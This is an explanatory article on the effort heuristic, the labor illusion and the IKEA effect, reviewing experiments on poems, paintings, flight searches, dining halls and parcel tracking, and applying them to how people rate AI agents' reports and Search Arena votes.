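# Effort Heuristic and Labor Illusion in Human Judgments of AI-Produced Work

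## What are the effort heuristic, the labor illusion and the IKEA effect?

The effort heuristic, the labor illusion and the IKEA effect are findings from social psychology and consumer research about how work affects the value people put on its results. The effort heuristic is the habit of judging a thing's quality by how much effort its maker seems to have put in. The labor illusion is the tendency to value a service more when its work is visible, even if the result is identical. The IKEA effect, named after the Swedish company whose furniture buyers assemble at home, is the tendency to overvalue things one has put one's own labor into. Researchers first described these effects between 2004 and 2012, using materials such as poems, flight searches and storage boxes. They are relevant to AI because many people now rate AI systems, and those systems show many signs of work.

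Suppose a town councillor asks an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools as well as writing text) for a research report on whether the town should buy electric buses. The finished report might be labelled "took 40 minutes", the screen might list the agent's searches as they happen, or the councillor might spend an hour steering the agent, rejecting its first outline and pointing it to better sources. In principle, the report could be identical in all three cases. The effects differ in whose effort is involved and how the person judging the report learns of it.

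| Effect | Whose effort | How the judge learns of it | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort heuristic | The maker's | Someone states it, or the judge guesses | The line "took 40 minutes" |
| Labor illusion | The maker's | The judge watches it happen | The searches scrolling past |
| IKEA effect | The judge's own | The judge feels it, having done the work | The hour of steering |

The idea of an effort heuristic goes back to Justin Kruger and three colleagues, who reported in 2004 that people tended to rate poems, paintings and pieces of armor higher when they believed the maker had spent longer on them. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Owning what one did not make*, describe it as the use of perceived effort to judge quality, value and liking, particularly where quality is ambiguous. Because the heuristic depends on perceived effort, a false belief about effort should work as well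 as a true one. A transport economist who can check the bus report's cost figures therefore has less need to judge its quality by effort than the councillor does.

Using the heuristic isn't always a mistake, because among human makers time and care often go together. People also don't seem to use it automatically. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that what people inferred from effort depended on whether they had in mind the folk theory that good art takes effort or the one that it takes talent. The effect is also less well established than its fame suggests. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the original experiments, with mixed results.

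The term "labor illusion" comes from *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011), which studied simulated travel and dating websites. Buell and Norton use it for a display of the work being done while the customer waits. It is clearer to call that display operational transparency, a term they also use, and to keep "labor illusion" for the rise in value that may follow. Otherwise a display that didn't raise value would still count as a labor illusion. Despite the word "illusion", the work on display may be real. The customer gets the same flights with or without the display, and people in *The Labor Illusion* could even prefer a site that made them wait over one that returned identical results at once.

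Buell and Norton have some evidence that showing work is more than a vivid way of telling people about it. In one experiment, people who read a list of the sites to be searched, and then waited, believed the service had searched more sites than did people who watched the search run, but they valued the service less. Buell and Norton think this is because watching a service work makes people feel grateful and want to give something back. If so, the effort heuristic is mainly an inference about the product, while the labor illusion is partly a feeling towards whoever provides it.

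The IKEA effect applies when the person judging a product has done some of the work. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) define it as the extra value people give to products they assembled, compared with objectively similar products they did not. The labor has to succeed. The extra value faded when people took their creations apart or never finished them. On that account, an hour spent steering an agent that never delivers a report should not raise the user's rating of the agent. The effect is also separate from customization. Norton and colleagues used plain black storage boxes in their first experiment because people could not tailor them to their own taste, so a higher bid could not reflect a better fit.

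That second restriction is hard to apply to AI-produced work, since an hour of steering nearly always customizes the result. The councillor's report now covers the routes and the budget the councillor cares about, so it may actually be worth more to that reader. The IKEA effect is also distinct from psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is "mine". Hong and colleagues point out that valuing something more doesn't establish that feeling, though ownership may still be part of the cause of the effect. *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, a study of British and Indian children, favours ownership as an explanation over the need to justify one's effort, partly because earlier work with children found no link between how much effort they put in and how much they valued what they made.

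### What a person sees of an agent's run

A user sees only part of an agent's work, usually some mixture of the final output, the tool calls, the reasoning trace and the wait. A tool call is one action the agent takes outside its own text, such as searching the web or running a program. The reasoning trace is the text the model produces while working towards an answer, which a product may show in full, in summary or not at all. All of these supply effort cues, meaning signs of how much work went in. One fair test of whether a cue is also evidence about the result is to ask whether it would look different if the result were bad.

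Waiting time does poorly on this test. Forty minutes might mean careful checking, but it could just as easily mean busy servers or an agent that kept repeating the same steps. A count of tool calls is not much better, since sixty searches could be wide coverage of the subject or failed attempts to find one page.

The contents of the calls can help a reader check the report. If the log lists the bus operator's accounts among the pages the agent opened, the councillor can open the same page and compare the figures. If a cost calculation ended in an error message, that is a reason to doubt the number in the report. The contents of a reasoning trace can also be useful. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at traces from chatbots with web search, which are simpler than full agents, and found the models breaking problems into parts, backtracking, reranking their sources and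 dropping irrelevant ones. Someone who follows such a trace may catch a wrong assumption, though the trace may not be a true record of how the model reached its answer. Someone who only notices that a log or trace is long has seen an effort cue and learned very little.

Raters are judging the final output, so its contents matter more than anything else on the screen. But the output also contains cues to effort, mainly its length and number of citations, and these can be poor guides even to effort. Miroyan and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, cited fewer sources than similar models without that step, and they attributed the difference to the reasoning models filtering their sources. If they are right, the extra work shortened the list, and a rater who judged effort by counting citations would have chosen the wrong system.

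### Pairwise votes and the Bradley-Terry model

Much of the evidence on how people rate AI answers comes from pairwise votes, in which a rater sees two outputs for the same request and chooses between them. On Search Arena, a public website that Miroyan and colleagues ran, a visitor typed a question, two anonymous chatbots with web search answered side by side, and the visitor could vote for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site collected more than 12,000 votes between March and May 2025.

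The voters had one advantage as judges because they had asked the questions and knew what they wanted, but they were not checking facts against a fixed standard. Excluding ties, three experts who judged a sample of 100 cases agreed with the voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Miroyan and colleagues therefore treat the winning answer as the one the voter preferred, not necessarily the correct one.

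To turn thousands of such votes into a ranking, analysts use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each system gets a score, and the difference between two scores fixes the chance that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^-(difference in score))

If the scores are equal, A's chance is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. If A leads by 1, its chance is about 73%. The analyst looks for the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

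The same machinery can handle features of the answers, such as length. The analyst adds a term to the difference in score:

difference in score = (score of A − score of B) + β × (how much more of the feature A's answer has)

Here β is the Bradley-Terry coefficient, which measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning after accounting for which systems were competing. Miroyan and colleagues first put the differences in each feature on a common scale, so that the coefficients for length and citations, for example, are roughly comparable. They say only that the differences are "normalized". The arithmetic below assumes they used the usual method, dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the differences spread.

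The coefficient was about 0.27 for citations that were irrelevant to the claims they accompanied. If two equally good systems, A and B, compete and A's answer has one standard deviation more of these citations, A's score is 0.27 higher. Since e^-0.27 is about 0.763, A's chance of winning is 1/1.763, or about 56.7%, rather than 50%. With two standard deviations more, the difference is 0.54 and A wins about 63% of the time.

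An advantage of 0.27 is about 47 points on the Elo scale, the chess-style rating Search Arena uses for its rankings. That is slightly less than the gap between the first and fifth of the twelve systems on its leaderboard, so it could reorder the top of the table if one system had this advantage in every contest. It matters much less in a lopsided match, where a system that already wins 90% of the time would win about 92%. Ties also reduce its effect, because the formula covers only wins and losses. In a side experiment that compared a Google model with and without web search, 45% of votes were ties. At that rate, a 57 to 43 split of the remaining votes raises A from about 27 wins in every 100 votes to about 31.

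A coefficient measures how a feature was associated with the votes, which does not show that the feature caused them. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational.

### Inflation

Inflation is the part of a rise in a rating that better work doesn't explain. Suppose the bus report scores 5.0 out of 7 when the agent works out of sight, and 5.6 when it runs for longer and shows its searches. If the longer run also improved the report, and that improvement alone would have raised the score to 5.4, the inflation is 0.2. The difficulty is in estimating the 5.4.

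A higher rating can't supply it, because more work can produce better work. Miroyan and colleagues found that giving Google's Gemini models access to web search greatly improved their accuracy on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions. A user who preferred the searching model on questions like those would simply have been right. (On ArenaHard-v2, a set of harder general requests scored by an AI judge, search made the same models do worse, so more work doesn't reliably help either.)

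The votes often don't show whether users are rewarding better answers or the look of thoroughness. Perplexity's search chatbot sonar-pro won 57.6% of its contests in its ordinary setting and 63.9% in a setting that drew on more search material, wrote longer answers and cited more sources. The extra material may well have improved the chatbot's analyses and recommendations, which the factual test SimpleQA doesn't measure. The two settings' nearly equal scores on that test, 92.6% and 93.2%, are therefore weak evidence that users were rewarding the look of thoroughness. Nearly every system scored around 90% on SimpleQA, and factual lookups made up only a fifth of what Search Arena's users asked for.

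Statistical controls have the same problem. When Miroyan and colleagues adjusted their scores for length, citation count and type of source, the systems' scores moved closer together. The leading systems may have been ahead because of how their answers looked. But longer answers with more citations may also have covered more ground, in which case the adjustment took away credit the systems deserved. Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that factual accuracy and coverage may correlate with the number of citations.

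The cleanest way to isolate the effect of an effort cue is to change only the cue and keep the result the same, as Buell and Norton did by returning the same itineraries to everyone. An experimenter can attach the line "took 40 minutes" or a replayed list of searches to one unchanging report. This is harder with the hour of steering, because steering changes the report. The experimenter then needs a separate judgment of the report's quality, for instance from raters who had no part in the work but know what the councillor needed.

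Even when the results are identical, whether a higher rating is a mistake depends on what the rating was supposed to measure. To measure value, Buell and Norton asked people whether the service was of high quality, whether they would want to use it, and what they would pay. Someone who enjoys watching a search unfold, or finds it reassuring, can sensibly give higher answers to the last two questions. But that person would be wrong to conclude that the bus report's cost figures were more accurate.

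## Do people rate the same work higher when told it took longer to make?

People often rate the same work higher when told it took longer to make, though less reliably than the fame of the idea suggests. Most of the evidence comes from human-made art, student talks and food, and none of it from AI agents. In a typical experiment, everyone judges the same object, and the only difference is whether they are told its maker spent many hours on it or few. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt ran three such experiments for the 2004 paper that named the effort heuristic.

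### The poem, the paintings and the armor

In Kruger and colleagues' first experiment, people read a poem, then said how much they liked it, how good it was and what a poetry magazine would pay for it. Some believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it, and the rest believed 4. The 18-hour group gave the poem a higher combined score for liking and quality and a higher price.

The second experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants heard that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half heard the reverse. They rated each painting and then compared the two directly. People preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought it had. Their price estimates shifted in much the same way.

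The participants who called themselves art experts relied on the stated hours about as much as the novices did. This is some evidence that expertise doesn't prevent this, but the experts were self-declared, and it isn't obvious what expertise would let someone check in an abstract painting.

In the third experiment, Kruger and colleagues asked people to rate pictures of medieval arms and armor. They told some participants that the last piece had taken the blacksmith 110 hours and others that it had taken 15. Half the participants saw a sharp image and half saw a low-resolution one. Participants again gave higher ratings when told the longer time, and the difference was larger among those who saw the low-resolution image. This is the original evidence that people rely more on effort when quality is harder to judge.

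The price estimates are harder to interpret than the quality ratings, because a reader might think that 18 hours of work deserves more pay than 4 without thinking the poem is any better. People seem to reward labor for its own sake. In *Ideas are cheap*, Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019) found that adults think those who put labor into something deserve more pay than those who supplied the ideas. *Is it Worth the Hustle?* replicated in Germany and Mexico an earlier finding that people consider harder workers more moral even when the extra work doesn't improve the result.

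What people say they would pay can also differ from what they say they prefer. Participants in *Struggle Premium* (2026), a study of effort cues in human and AI works, showed little explicit preference for the human works, but the effects on their hypothetical willingness to pay were stronger. Quality ratings are therefore the most relevant measure of whether stated effort makes work look better.

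### The replications

Nearly twenty years later, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments with people from MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They replicated the painting result but not the poem result. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it on Prolific, an online panel of research participants, with mixed results.

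FORRT lists no other replication of the 2004 paper and none of its armor experiment, though an atlas can miss studies. The claim that effort matters more when quality is hard to see is probably the most quoted qualification of the effort heuristic, but its only direct support is that one experiment.

One plausible reason the painting result replicated and the poem result did not is that four hours is hard to judge on its own. Few people know how long a poem usually takes, so a reader told "4 hours" can't easily tell whether the poet put in a little effort or a lot. In the painting experiment, each person saw two times, and 4 hours is clearly short next to 26. The ratio between the longer and shorter times was also larger for the paintings, at 6.5 to 1 compared with 4.5 to 1 for the poem.

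Another possible explanation is that people who see two paintings with very different times attached guess what result the experimenter wants and rate the paintings accordingly. Showing both paintings together makes the hours easiest to use in judging quality, but it also makes the purpose of the study easiest to guess, so the outcome of the replications alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

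A pairwise vote between AI answers, each labelled with its running time, would resemble the painting experiment. A single report labelled "took 40 minutes" is closer to the poem experiment, and a councillor who doesn't know how long such reports normally take may learn little from the number. If the first explanation is right, a stated time should affect votes between two systems more than it affects a score for one.

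### Input bias

A year before the effort heuristic was named, *The input bias* (Chinander and Schweitzer, 2003) examined a similar problem in management, such as an employee getting a good review for spending long hours in the office. Input bias means letting the amount of time or resources spent influence a judgment of the outcome. It is broader than the effort heuristic because the input can be money as well as work.

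In the first study, 83 people watched two recorded student talks, one on electronic ink and one on optical switches. One group read that the first speaker had prepared for 8 hours and 34 minutes and the second for 37 minutes. The other group read the same times with the speakers swapped. In the second study, 60 people tasted two kinds of chocolate fudge and read that one came from very expensive machinery and the other from inexpensive machinery. In the third, 63 students watched the electronic ink talk and learned the preparation time only afterward. In the fourth, 160 people in a campus food court compared lemon and raspberry iced tea after reading the same claims about machinery. Half got tea with sugar, and the rest got tea with salt and lime juice.

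| What people judged | Rating with the larger input | Rating with the smaller input | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic ink talk, time given before | 7.11 | 5.86 | 0.7 |
| Optical switches talk, time given before | 7.38 | 6.62 | 0.5 |
| Fudge B compared with fudge A | 5.00 | 3.43 | 1.0 |
| Electronic ink talk, time given after | 7.65 | 6.21 | 1.0 |
| Sweet raspberry tea compared with lemon | 4.60 | 3.48 | 0.7 |
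| Salty raspberry tea compared with lemon | 4.28 | 4.68 | −0.3 |

Talks are scored out of 10. The food comparisons run from 1 to 7, where 4 means no difference and higher numbers favor fudge B or the raspberry tea. The last column is each difference divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, which puts the studies on one scale. Every difference is statistically significant except the one for the salty tea.

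These effects are large for one line of background information, but they come from small groups. With 63 people, an estimate of 1.0 is compatible with a true effect of about 0.5 to 1.5, and given what happened with the poem, it would be unwise to assume the true effect is near the top of that range.

The third study is the most informative about how the bias works. Raters who already know the preparation time may watch a talk differently, noticing the polish if it was long and the stumbles if it was short. Chinander and Schweitzer call this selective encoding. Students in the third study couldn't do this because they learned the preparation time only after the talk, but their ratings still differed by 1.44 points. Perhaps people associate large inputs with good results, as Chinander and Schweitzer think, and adjust their ratings when they learn the time.

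#### Did people know the inputs were irrelevant?

Most participants said afterwards that the input should not affect their rating (77% in the first study, 83% in the fudge study and 65% in the third), but their ratings shifted with it anyway. Fudge tasters who said machine cost should not matter gave average scores of 3.41 and 5.09, depending on which fudge had the expensive machine, close to the whole group's 3.43 and 5.00. People who said the cost had not influenced them were also swayed.

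The first study provides weaker evidence on this point. Among people who thought preparation time should not matter, the difference for the optical switches talk was not statistically significant. Among those who thought it had not influenced them, the difference was not significant for either talk, though this group had fewer than 40 people and the averages differed in the usual direction.

Another problem with saying that people knowingly used irrelevant information is that Chinander and Schweitzer asked for these opinions after the ratings were in. People said the input was irrelevant when asked, but they may not have decided that while they were scoring, and quite possibly most of them hadn't thought about it either way.

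Preparation time may also have been relevant. One of the five items in the score for a talk was the speaker's knowledge of the subject, and a student who prepared for a whole day probably does know more than one who took 37 minutes. Answers to the five items agreed closely, so this item alone can't account for the whole difference. But a good opinion of the speaker's knowledge could have raised the ratings on the other four items, which would also produce close agreement.

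Chinander and Schweitzer doubt that awareness of the bias, or even payment for accuracy, would correct it. For important decisions they recommend blind review, in which the judge never learns what went into the work. They also suspect that asking people to justify a rating could make the bias worse, because hours sound like an objective reason. They did not test any of these ideas, but blind review is appealing when the people being judged control how long the work appears to have taken. Chinander and Schweitzer mention a Japanese bicycle company that took three weeks to deliver a custom bicycle it could build in under three hours, and conjecture that the delay made the bicycle seem more valuable to its buyer.

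### When effort counts against the work

Two experiments by Cho and Schwarz make it hard to argue that people always treat more effort as a sign of better work. If they did, longer hours would never lower their ratings. In one experiment, participants were introduced to either the idea that good art takes effort or the idea that good art takes talent, and only the first group took high effort as a sign of high quality. On its own, this result isn't very surprising, because the experimenters had more or less told participants which rule to apply.

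In the other experiment, Cho and Schwarz changed only the order of two questions, so that some people judged the quality of the work first and others judged the artist's talent first. The order affected which theory came to mind, and again people inferred quality from effort only when it was the effort theory. Cho and Schwarz conclude that people can form such a heuristic on the spot, from whichever belief the task has just brought to mind.

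This changes how to read the 2004 results. Kruger and colleagues asked questions about liking, quality and price, which don't disturb the theory that more effort means better work. If the questionnaire had first asked "How gifted is this poet?", telling raters that the poem took 18 hours might not have raised their ratings. Similarly, asking raters how capable an AI agent seems could change how they interpret its running time in the next question. None of these studies tested that.

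Emanuele Arielli describes two attitudes in the history of art, one that admires the apparent ease of a skilled hand and a Romantic one that values the artist's inner struggle. A person can hold both without noticing, applying one to a cathedral and the other to a sketch.

Effort can even lower a rating. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used twenty drawings from an earlier test of everyday creativity, which psychologists call "little-c" to distinguish it from professional accomplishment. Across three experiments, undergraduates rated the drawings as less creative when told they had taken a lot of effort. Zhang and colleagues suggest that raters hold different beliefs about professional and everyday creativity, so they count effort in a professional's favor but against an amateur. Raters might, for example, see long hours on an oil painting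 as dedication but long hours on a doodle as a shortage of ideas. The students were rating creativity in particular, though, and might have given higher marks for how carefully the drawings were made.

People also favor talent even when they say they value effort more. In *Naturals and strivers*, Tsay and Banaji (2011) found that experts who said they valued hard training more than innate ability still favored a person they thought was naturally gifted over an equally accomplished one they thought had succeeded through hard work. Tsay later found the same preference in judgments of entrepreneurs. Scientific American reported that in one experiment, a "striver" needed an advantage such as $39,000 more capital, an IQ 28 points higher or four and a half more years as a leader to match a "natural".

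These studies are about where a person's ability comes from, not how long they spent on one piece of work. A naturally talented painter can still spend 26 hours on a painting. But like the fudge study, they show that people's stated principles can fail to predict their judgments. The fudge tasters said inputs shouldn't count, yet inputs affected their ratings. The experts said effort should count for more, but they chose the natural.

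### What difference does it make if quality is hard to judge?

There is a sensible way to use effort as evidence, and it shows why the blurred armor might have gained more from its 110 hours. Suppose a judge combines what the object looks like with what its history would lead one to expect:

estimated quality = w × (quality as it appears) + (1 − w) × (quality expected from the effort)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and it is higher when the judge gets a clearer view. Say a piece of armor looks like a 6 out of 10, and the judge would expect an 8 from 110 hours of work and a 5 from 15 hours. With a sharp picture and w at 0.9, the two estimates are 6.2 and 5.9. With a poor picture and w at 0.6, they are 6.8 and 5.6. The stated hours now make a difference of 1.2 points, where before they made a difference of 0.3. (The numbers are invented.)

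Judging work this way is a mistake only when the stated hours are false or when longer hours don't go with higher quality. Chinander and Schweitzer point out, for example, that longer hospital stays bring a greater risk of infection.

The rest of the evidence only partly supports this. Chinander and Schweitzer expect input bias to be strongest when outcomes are hard to evaluate and inputs are easy to measure. Yet they chose fudge because it is simple to judge, and the effect of machine cost on judgments of the fudge was among the largest they found. Perhaps two decent samples are hard to rank even though fudge is easy to taste. That would matter for AI answers, because a reader can find two answers clear and still have trouble saying which is better.

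The art experts don't fit well either, because training should help them judge quality more clearly and so give less weight to the hours spent. One possible explanation is that some qualities can't be judged clearly, even by experts. Psychologists distinguish tasks with one correct solution from open-ended tasks, which have many, and making an artwork is open-ended. They commonly measure the originality of open-ended work by having experts rate it, but Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025) note in *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* that studies differ on how reliable those ratings are. Expertise may therefore reduce the influence of the hours only when raters can check the quality they are judging.

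In the main study, the story about expensive machinery did not raise ratings of the salty tea, which was clearly bad. In a small pilot test, tasters had given the salty teas less than 2 out of 7, against more than 5.5 for the sweet ones. Chinander and Schweitzer argue that a bad experience puts people on their guard, so they think harder and rely less on rules of thumb. It may equally be that people can judge salted tea without a hint, or that they don't much care which of two bad drinks is better. On any of these explanations, effort cues should do little for an AI agent's report that is obviously broken, but could have more effect among reports that all look competent.

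The formula can also explain Cho and Schwarz's result, because the quality that a judge expects from long hours depends on the judge's beliefs. Someone who thinks that good work comes easily to the talented will expect less from 110 hours than from 15, and will rate the work lower when told it took longer. On this account, the effect's direction depends on the person's beliefs and its size on how hard the object is to judge. No one has tested the two together, but the combination would explain why more stated hours raised ratings of the paintings, more expensive machinery didn't improve ratings of the salty tea, and being told of high effort lowered ratings of the amateur drawings. It also means that visible effort won't always improve ratings of hard-to-check work. A councillor who expects a good AI agent to be fast could mark the bus report down for taking 40 minutes, and would probably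 do so most readily in the parts that are hardest to verify.

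## Why does watching a service work make people value it more?

Watching a service work probably makes people value it more because it convinces them that the service is trying hard for them. A running display lets people see the work, whereas a label such as "took 40 minutes" leaves them to imagine it. Buell and Norton's experiments are good evidence that the display matters, but weaker evidence for their view that gratitude is the reason. The research covers websites, kitchens and parcel deliveries, but not AI agents.

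### The display, the wait and the amount of work

On their simulated websites, Buell and Norton could change what people saw during a search, how long it lasted and how much work the site seemed to do.

In the first experiment, 266 people looked for the same flight online. One group got the results immediately. The others waited 10 to 60 seconds and saw a progress bar. Half of the waiting conditions also showed a changing list of the sites being searched and an animation of fares coming in. The animation ran faster or slower to fit the wait, so people who waited longer didn't see more work. People who saw this display rated the service's value at an average of 5.36 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.96 for people who saw only the bar, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

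The display group gave higher ratings at all six waits, but ratings tended to fall as the wait grew, with or without the display. The combinations of wait and display averaged fewer than 20 people each, too few to show whether the display's benefit shrinks over a minute. Buell and Norton think the benefit began to decline after 30 seconds on the travel site and after 15 on the dating site. They suspect this point depends on how long people expect a service to take, so it may differ for a chatbot that types out its answer.

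Waiting can also help sellers. *Hate the wait?* reports that customers who waited longer sometimes bought more, apparently because they took the wait as a sign that the product was worth having, even though they felt worse about waiting. However, the analysis left out customers who gave up waiting.

In the second experiment, 118 people in a laboratory tried two travel sites that returned the same flights, one instantly and the other after 30 or 60 seconds, and then chose between them. When the slower site showed its work, 62% chose it at 30 seconds and 63% at 60. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% chose it at 30 seconds and 23% at 60. The display clearly made the slower site more popular, but it is less certain that most people would rather wait. If the groups were about equal in size, about 37 of 59 people chose the slower site with the display. A split at least that uneven would occur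 about 7% of the time if people had no preference.

Buell and Norton tested whether the amount of work matters by having 116 people wait 30 seconds while a flight-search site searched either 3 or 36 other sites. The best flight was the same either way. Showing the work raised the average value rating from 4.46 to 4.89, and also raised satisfaction and how much people expected to use the service. The number of sites made no significant difference to value, although people noticed it, guessing an average of about 13 sites when there were 36 and 7 when there were 3.

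The amount of work may still matter. The display added 0.69 points when the site searched 36 other sites and 0.21 when it searched 3. By a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, the gap between those two figures has a margin of error of about 0.8, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. Still, the results suggest that people respond much more to seeing work than to how much of it there is.

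### From the display to gratitude

Buell and Norton propose that the display makes people think the site is working hard, which makes them grateful to the company, and that this gratitude makes them value the service more. They tested this explanation in their third experiment, with 143 people and another flight search.

| What people saw | Value | Effort | Gratitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results at once | 4.76 | 5.07 | 4.90 |
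| 30 seconds with a progress bar | 3.82 | 4.59 | 3.44 |
| A list of sites, then 30 seconds with a progress bar | 4.49 | 4.75 | 4.43 |
| 30 seconds with the running display | 5.13 | 5.50 | 5.19 |

All three scores are out of 7. A blank wait seems to have greatly reduced how much people valued the service, and most of the display's advantage over the progress bar came from offsetting that loss. Compared with instant results, the display raised value by only 0.37. The score for the blank wait is also uncertain, because the published statistics imply that only 18 people were in that group.

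People who waited with only a progress bar rated the site's effort lower, on average, than people who got their flight results immediately. In the studies of paintings and student talks, by contrast, a longer stated time often raised ratings. Perhaps people see hours spent painting as work but attribute seconds of loading to a slow website.

The static list named roughly 100 sites, so Buell and Norton think the running display's advantage comes from more than the information it gives. But the display was also livelier than a progress bar, and they did not test an equally lively animation unrelated to the search. Some of the benefit may have come from relieving boredom.

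#### What the mediation analysis can show

A mediation analysis asks whether one thing affects another by way of something in between. Buell and Norton used a set of regressions to estimate each link in their chain. The link from display to perceived effort was 0.23, from effort to gratitude 0.58, and from gratitude to value 0.68. Each number is the expected change, in standard deviations, when the previous item in the chain rises by one standard deviation. Multiplying them gives the effect that passes along the whole chain:

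0.23 × 0.58 × 0.68 ≈ 0.09

Buell and Norton call this full mediation because the links that skip a step were not statistically significant. But those links weren't zero, and including them brings the display's total effect to about 0.22, of which the full chain accounts for roughly two-fifths. When Buell and Norton repeated the analysis in the experiment with 3 or 36 sites, one such link was significant. It appears to be the one from perceived effort directly to value, as the effort heuristic would predict.

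The experimenters assigned the display at random, so differences between the groups are good evidence of what it caused. They did not assign gratitude, so people may have felt grateful because they already thought the service was good. Participants also answered the questions about value before those about effort or gratitude. The questions overlap as well. The effort score includes the site's expertise and thoroughness, and the gratitude score includes how positive people felt toward the company, so anyone who liked the site would tend to score high on everything. The answers fit Buell and Norton's chain, but they would also fit some other chains.

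A better test would change how grateful people feel while keeping the work the same. *Giving Firms an "E" for Effort* (Morales, 2005) came closer to this in three laboratory experiments. When firms put extra effort into making or displaying their products, people were willing to pay more, were more inclined to choose the store and rated the firm more highly, even if the products were no better. But when people thought the effort was meant to persuade them, they did not feel grateful or reward the firm.

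It is hard to explain with the effort heuristic alone why a firm's motive would matter, because motive doesn't change how hard the firm worked. Still, suspicion could lower people's opinion of a firm even if gratitude plays little part. Suspicion is also a practical risk for anyone who fakes a display of work. Buell and Norton see no ethical problem in showing real work, but think that inventing work or prolonging it comes closer to being unethical. They warn that customers who notice may stop giving any credit for effort.

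### When the result is poor

Visible work can also lower ratings. In the fifth experiment, 280 people in a laboratory used an imitation dating site called "Perfect Match". Everyone got a match with a compatibility score of 96.4%, but the match's photograph was one that a separate group had rated as attractive, average or unattractive. The display showed a counter running through 127 candidates, along with the traits the participant had asked for.

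| Photograph and wait | Results at once | Progress bar | Running display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, 15 seconds | 3.34 | 3.05 | 4.06 |
| Attractive, 30 seconds | 3.34 | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| Unattractive, 15 seconds | 3.24 | 3.23 | 2.47 |
| Unattractive, 30 seconds | 3.24 | 2.58 | 2.10 |

When results were instant, the photograph hardly affected the value rating. After people watched the search for 15 seconds, the rating was 1.59 points higher with an attractive match than with an unattractive one. People may attribute a bad instant match to a cursory search, but that explanation is harder to accept after watching the site go through 127 people. This result is also the best evidence that relief from boredom isn't the whole explanation, since a pleasant distraction shouldn't lower the rating for a bad match.

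The display's harm was clearer than its benefit. Compared with instant results, the display produced only a marginally significant gain for attractive matches at 15 seconds, and the gain had largely disappeared by 30 seconds. For average photographs, no comparison was significant.

People could see at a glance that they didn't like a photograph. A councillor who watches an agent search for 40 minutes and then gets an obviously broken report might be equally harsh. But the councillor may not notice a hard-to-spot mistake in the cost figures, and would then still give the agent credit for its visible work.

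### Kitchens and parcels

In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay (2014) tested the idea in a university dining hall where a wall hid the cooks at the grill. They put a tablet with silent video on each side of the wall, varied who could see whom over two weeks, and surveyed 328 customers.

| Who could see the other side | Satisfaction with the food | Value of the service |
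|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.68 | 4.48 |
| Customers only | 4.87 | 4.43 |
| Cooks only | 5.15 | 4.70 |
| Both | 5.49 | 5.19 |

Letting customers watch the cooks made no significant difference by itself, but the test was weak because only 18% of customers had noticed the tablets. Letting the cooks see the customers made a larger difference, apparently because the cooks did better work. When both could see each other, the cooks handled orders more conscientiously and were less likely to overcook the food. One cook said of the customers, "they appreciate it, and I appreciate that." Customers who rate eggs higher because they are better cooked are not overvaluing them.

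The 2014 draft reports that when customers and cooks could see each other, satisfaction with the food rose by 17.3% and cooking time fell by 13.2%. The 2017 journal version reports a 22.2% rise and a 19.2% fall. A 2015 revision attributes the larger figures to "fully specified models", presumably regressions with more controls.

A smaller experiment at another dining hall removed the possibility of better cooking by having 48 people collect sandwiches that the staff had already made. Some first waited in line where they could see the sandwich station at work, and the others went straight to the cooler. Those who watched valued the service more but were no more satisfied with the sandwich, although the study is too small to rule out a modest effect on the sandwich ratings. If the same thing happens with AI, showing an agent's searches might improve people's opinion of the agent without doing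 much for their opinion of its report, so the results would depend heavily on how the rating question was worded.

Buell and colleagues also showed people videos of a sandwich counter from the customer's side. People rated the value of the service at 5.33 when they saw the cook make the sandwich, 3.97 when they saw the cook but not the work, and 4.42 when they saw neither. Seeing the work seems to have mattered more than seeing the cook, although the analysis included only the 86 of 160 participants who watched at least half of the two-minute video.

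Real displays also show when nothing is happening. Bray (2023), in *Operational Transparency*, studied 4.68 million parcel deliveries by the logistics arm of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Customers could follow each parcel in an app and then score the delivery out of 5. Parcels with more tracking steps did not score higher, averaging 4.83 with four steps and 4.79 with ten.

The timing of the steps made more difference. For a delivery that took 100 hours, Bray estimates that moving the average step from hour 20 to hour 80 raised the score about as much as delivering the parcel 27 hours sooner. Customers may remember the end of a wait best, or a quick start may raise their expectations and make a later gap in updates disappointing. Bray's study can't establish whether tracking itself raises scores, because every parcel had it and customers had to open the app to look.

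No direct replication of Buell and Norton's five experiments appears to exist, successful or failed. One would be useful because many of their groups were small. They also excluded 17 people from the third experiment and 16 from the fourth for unusually high guesses about the number of sites searched. The display may have influenced those guesses, so the exclusions could have distorted the comparison.

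### Does it make sense to feel grateful to software?

We usually feel grateful for what someone chose to do for us. MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, quotes Morales's explanation that people see effort as controllable and feel grateful to firms that meet a moral responsibility to work hard. Bridger's *Gratitude mediates consumer responses to marketing communications* advises organizations to stress that their services are valuable, costly to provide and offered out of a genuine desire to help. Gratitude is harder to apply to a flight search, which doesn't get tired and has no obvious desire to help anyone.

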